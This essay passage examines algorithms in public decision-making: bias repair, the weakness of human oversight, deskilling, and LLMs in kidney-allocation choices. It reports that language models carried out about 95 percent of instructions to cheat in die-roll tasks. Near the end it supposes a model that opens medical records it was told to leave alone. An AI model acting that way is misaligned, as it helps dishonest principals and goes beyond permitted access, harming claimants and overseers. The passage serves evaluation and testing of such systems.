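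One common mistake is to predict a single outcome when the people making the decision care about several. For example, a prediction of reoffending covers only part of what a judge must consider in sentencing. Another is to ignore that outcomes are missing for people whom judges kept in jail, a problem called selective labels. Ludwig and Mullainathan think such mistakes persist because nothing stops them. Agencies often buy algorithms from outside companies and cannot tell whether the algorithms work. New medicines must go through randomized trials, but no similar rule covered algorithms when the two economists wrote.

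Ludwig and Mullainathan also think that algorithms are easier to repair than people. If half of all arrests of minority residents in a city were false and none of the arrests of white residents were, an algorithm without information about race would have to treat every past arrest as equally good evidence of risk. An algorithm with that information could learn to give arrests of minority residents less weight, though discrimination law may forbid this. By contrast, experiments with job applications have documented discrimination by employers, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that little has changed in two decades.

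Their own tool for New York supports their case. It recommended release for 83.9 percent of Black defendants and 83.5 percent of white defendants, and it passed the calibration test that the old tool seemed to fail. The health-care algorithm also supports their case, because changing its target greatly reduced the disparity. In Robodebt, people chose to use averaging when they could have asked for payslips.

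But a repairable flaw still harms people until someone repairs it. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to explain the bias because they had an algorithm's inputs, predictions and outcomes, which companies usually keep to themselves. Ludwig and Mullainathan also admit that the same flawed institutions would have to choose and buy the better algorithms. Premise 2 is about a particular system in a particular office, so the office needs evidence that its own system is well built, not just that someone could build a good one.

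### People who are supposed to catch the errors

Governments often respond to these risks by requiring a person to oversee the system, as the EU's AI Act will in many cases. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they reject its advice they often make the decision worse, as most of the bail judges did when they overrode a risk score.

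Green also thought the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can reassure the public that a person is in charge, and later blame that person for an error she had little chance of catching. He would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had human oversight. Its doctors received extra information about patients with scores above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enroll them. Of the patients enrolled in the program, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised it to 26.9 percent. Administrative rules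 also affected enrollment, but the doctors do not seem to have corrected much of the bias.

In New York, the judges overseeing the new tool may have introduced a racial disparity. The tool recommended release at almost the same rate for Black and white defendants, but the judges' final decisions favored white defendants by three percentage points.

Wood and Rebera explain that a person with the authority to intervene may still be unable to, because she doesn't understand the system, trusts it too readily, or is too slow, as anyone would be in high-frequency trading. They also describe a case in which oversight works. A system flags an unarmed man as a threat, but the operator watches the video and sees that he has no weapon. She has her own evidence and time to look at it. A reviewer who saw only the averaged income in a Robodebt case would have had nothing to check it against.

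A program that gets good results alone may get worse results with a human reviewer. To find out, the office has to test the two together, giving reviewers their normal workload and the same information they would have on the job.

### Losing the skill to decide

Oversight also requires people who can still do the job. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns of "moral deskilling" in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Like Aristotle, she holds that people acquire practical wisdom by making moral decisions repeatedly and learning from them. If machines take over the decisions, people may lose the skill or never develop it. Vallor worries about this in war and in caring for the sick, but she also thinks well-designed technology could help people improve their moral skills.

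A program's results in its first year could be a poor guide to its results in its tenth, because its reviewers change. Suppose the first reviewers are former officials who have decided thousands of claims, but ten years later most reviewers have only ever checked the program's answers. If the later reviewers catch fewer errors, the results will get worse even if the program and the claims stay the same.

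Replacing officials with a program also makes the program harder to stop. Suppose an office with 100,000 cases has kept 50 of its 1,000 officials. If the office shuts the program down, those 50 can decide only 5,000 cases a year, and the other 95,000 people will have to wait. The manager will be tempted to leave the program running even if there are doubts about its decisions.

Vallor's argument is philosophical, and an office cannot use it to predict how quickly its officials will lose their skill. The office could guard against that loss at little expense by having its 50 officials decide a random 5 percent of cases without seeing the program's answers. They would stay in practice, and the office could compare their decisions with the program's throughout the year, but they still could not take over the whole caseload in an emergency.

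### Delegation and dishonesty

A system can also change what the people in charge of it are willing to do. In their first experiment, Köbis and colleagues gave 597 people a task with ten die rolls. Participants earned more for reporting higher numbers, up to six cents a roll. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple machine that reported for them.

| Method of reporting | Share of people who were honest |
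|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Giving the machine a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report every 2 as a 6, whereas turning a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes it easier for people to cheat without feeling dishonest. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same as in the first.

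The last figure probably exaggerates how many people intended to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time. But the fall from 95 to 75 percent did not involve the dial. People who used the dial or the example data were also more likely to cheat as much as possible.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which the researchers gave to other people and to language models. With the die rolls, there was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. But the people who received instructions to cheat fully carried out about 25 to 40 percent of them, even though they lost money by refusing, while the models carried out about 95 percent with the die rolls and about 60 percent in a second task, which involved hiding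 income from a tax that went to the Red Cross.

Suppose 20 of an institution's 100 managers ask their staff to cheat. If staff obey 40 percent of the time, eight of those managers get what they want, compared with 19 if the managers instead use a machine that obeys 95 percent of the time.

A machine's lack of conscience may affect outcomes when someone gives it improper instructions. If a minister who wanted to cut spending ordered officials to refuse valid claims, some of them would object or tell a journalist. A program would refuse the claims once its settings were changed. Human resistance is not a reliable safeguard, since the Robodebt scheme continued for years despite objections from public servants. Even so, tests of how accurately a program follows proper instructions do not show what will happen when it is given improper ones.

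Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it made them more cooperative in a game where group members must contribute to avoid a shared loss. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues also involved small sums, American participants and models that companies have since replaced. An office should not assume its managers would cheat at the same rates, but it has good reason to avoid vague controls like the dial. It could also record every instruction managers give the program, which is easier than recording what they say to officials.

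### Language models in moral decisions

The tasks in those experiments had honest answers, but many high-stakes decisions have no answer that everyone accepts. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine language models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and compared the models' choices with people's choices in earlier studies. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

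When one patient was better placed in every respect, over 90 percent of people typically chose the same patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted, most of the models often chose the patient that only a minority of people chose. For example, they gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and less to how long the patient had waited. Some models based every choice on a single fact. The two DeepSeek models always favored the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits.

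A hospital that tested a model on easy cases could conclude that the model shared people's values, and then find that it decided differently from people in the hard cases, where the hospital would most want help.

The models also disagreed with themselves much less than people disagreed with one another. In one set of 14 choices, 17 percent of the human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of each model's answers. When the researchers let them flip a coin instead of choosing, people did so fairly often and the models hardly ever did.

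Decisiveness can be an advantage, since a patient may reasonably object if her chance of getting a kidney depends on which doctor is on duty. But if every hospital used the same model, the same kinds of patients would lose every close call, and nobody would see that reasonable people disagree about those cases. This resembles correlated error, except that people may never agree on whether the decisions were errors.

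Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77 percent of people's choices after training, up from 58 percent. A decision tree, which is a simple sequence of yes-or-no questions, did about as well. The trained models also began to choose the coin, but over 60 percent of the times they did, the person had made a definite choice.

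People's own moral views can be unsettled, which is part of the difficulty in modelling them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they were unsure of some of their judgments. Although 13 thought AI could be useful, 17 wanted it used cautiously and under significant human oversight. A model that matched a participant's stated views at the start of the interview might have been inaccurate by the end.

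Small changes in wording can also change a system's moral judgements. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three models to apply one ethical theory to differently framed versions of the same scenario, and found contradictions in up to 78 percent of the pairs of answers they compared. This is weak evidence about the best current systems, because the models were small, each gave only three answers per scenario and theory, and some versions raised slightly different moral issues, which could justify different answers. The benefits office could run a similar test by submitting the same claim in several wordings and counting how often the decision changed.

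The kidney studies used invented patients and models that are no longer the most capable. Newer models may do better, but they can also take many more actions without supervision, which creates a different risk. Suppose a developer finds that a new model does not reliably stay within the limits of what it has permission to do.

A model like this might decide claims very accurately but sometimes open medical records that the office had told it to leave alone. The office would need a test that recorded which files the model opened, because counting wrongful refusals would not reveal the problem. A developer that ran such a test could withhold the model before any office used it.

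Rare violations are much harder to find. If a model exceeded its authority in one claim out of 1,000, a test of 500 claims would have about a 61 percent chance of finding no violations, but the model would commit about 100 in 100,000 claims. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, the office would need about 3,000 test claims with no violations, and those claims would have to resemble the ones the model would later decide.
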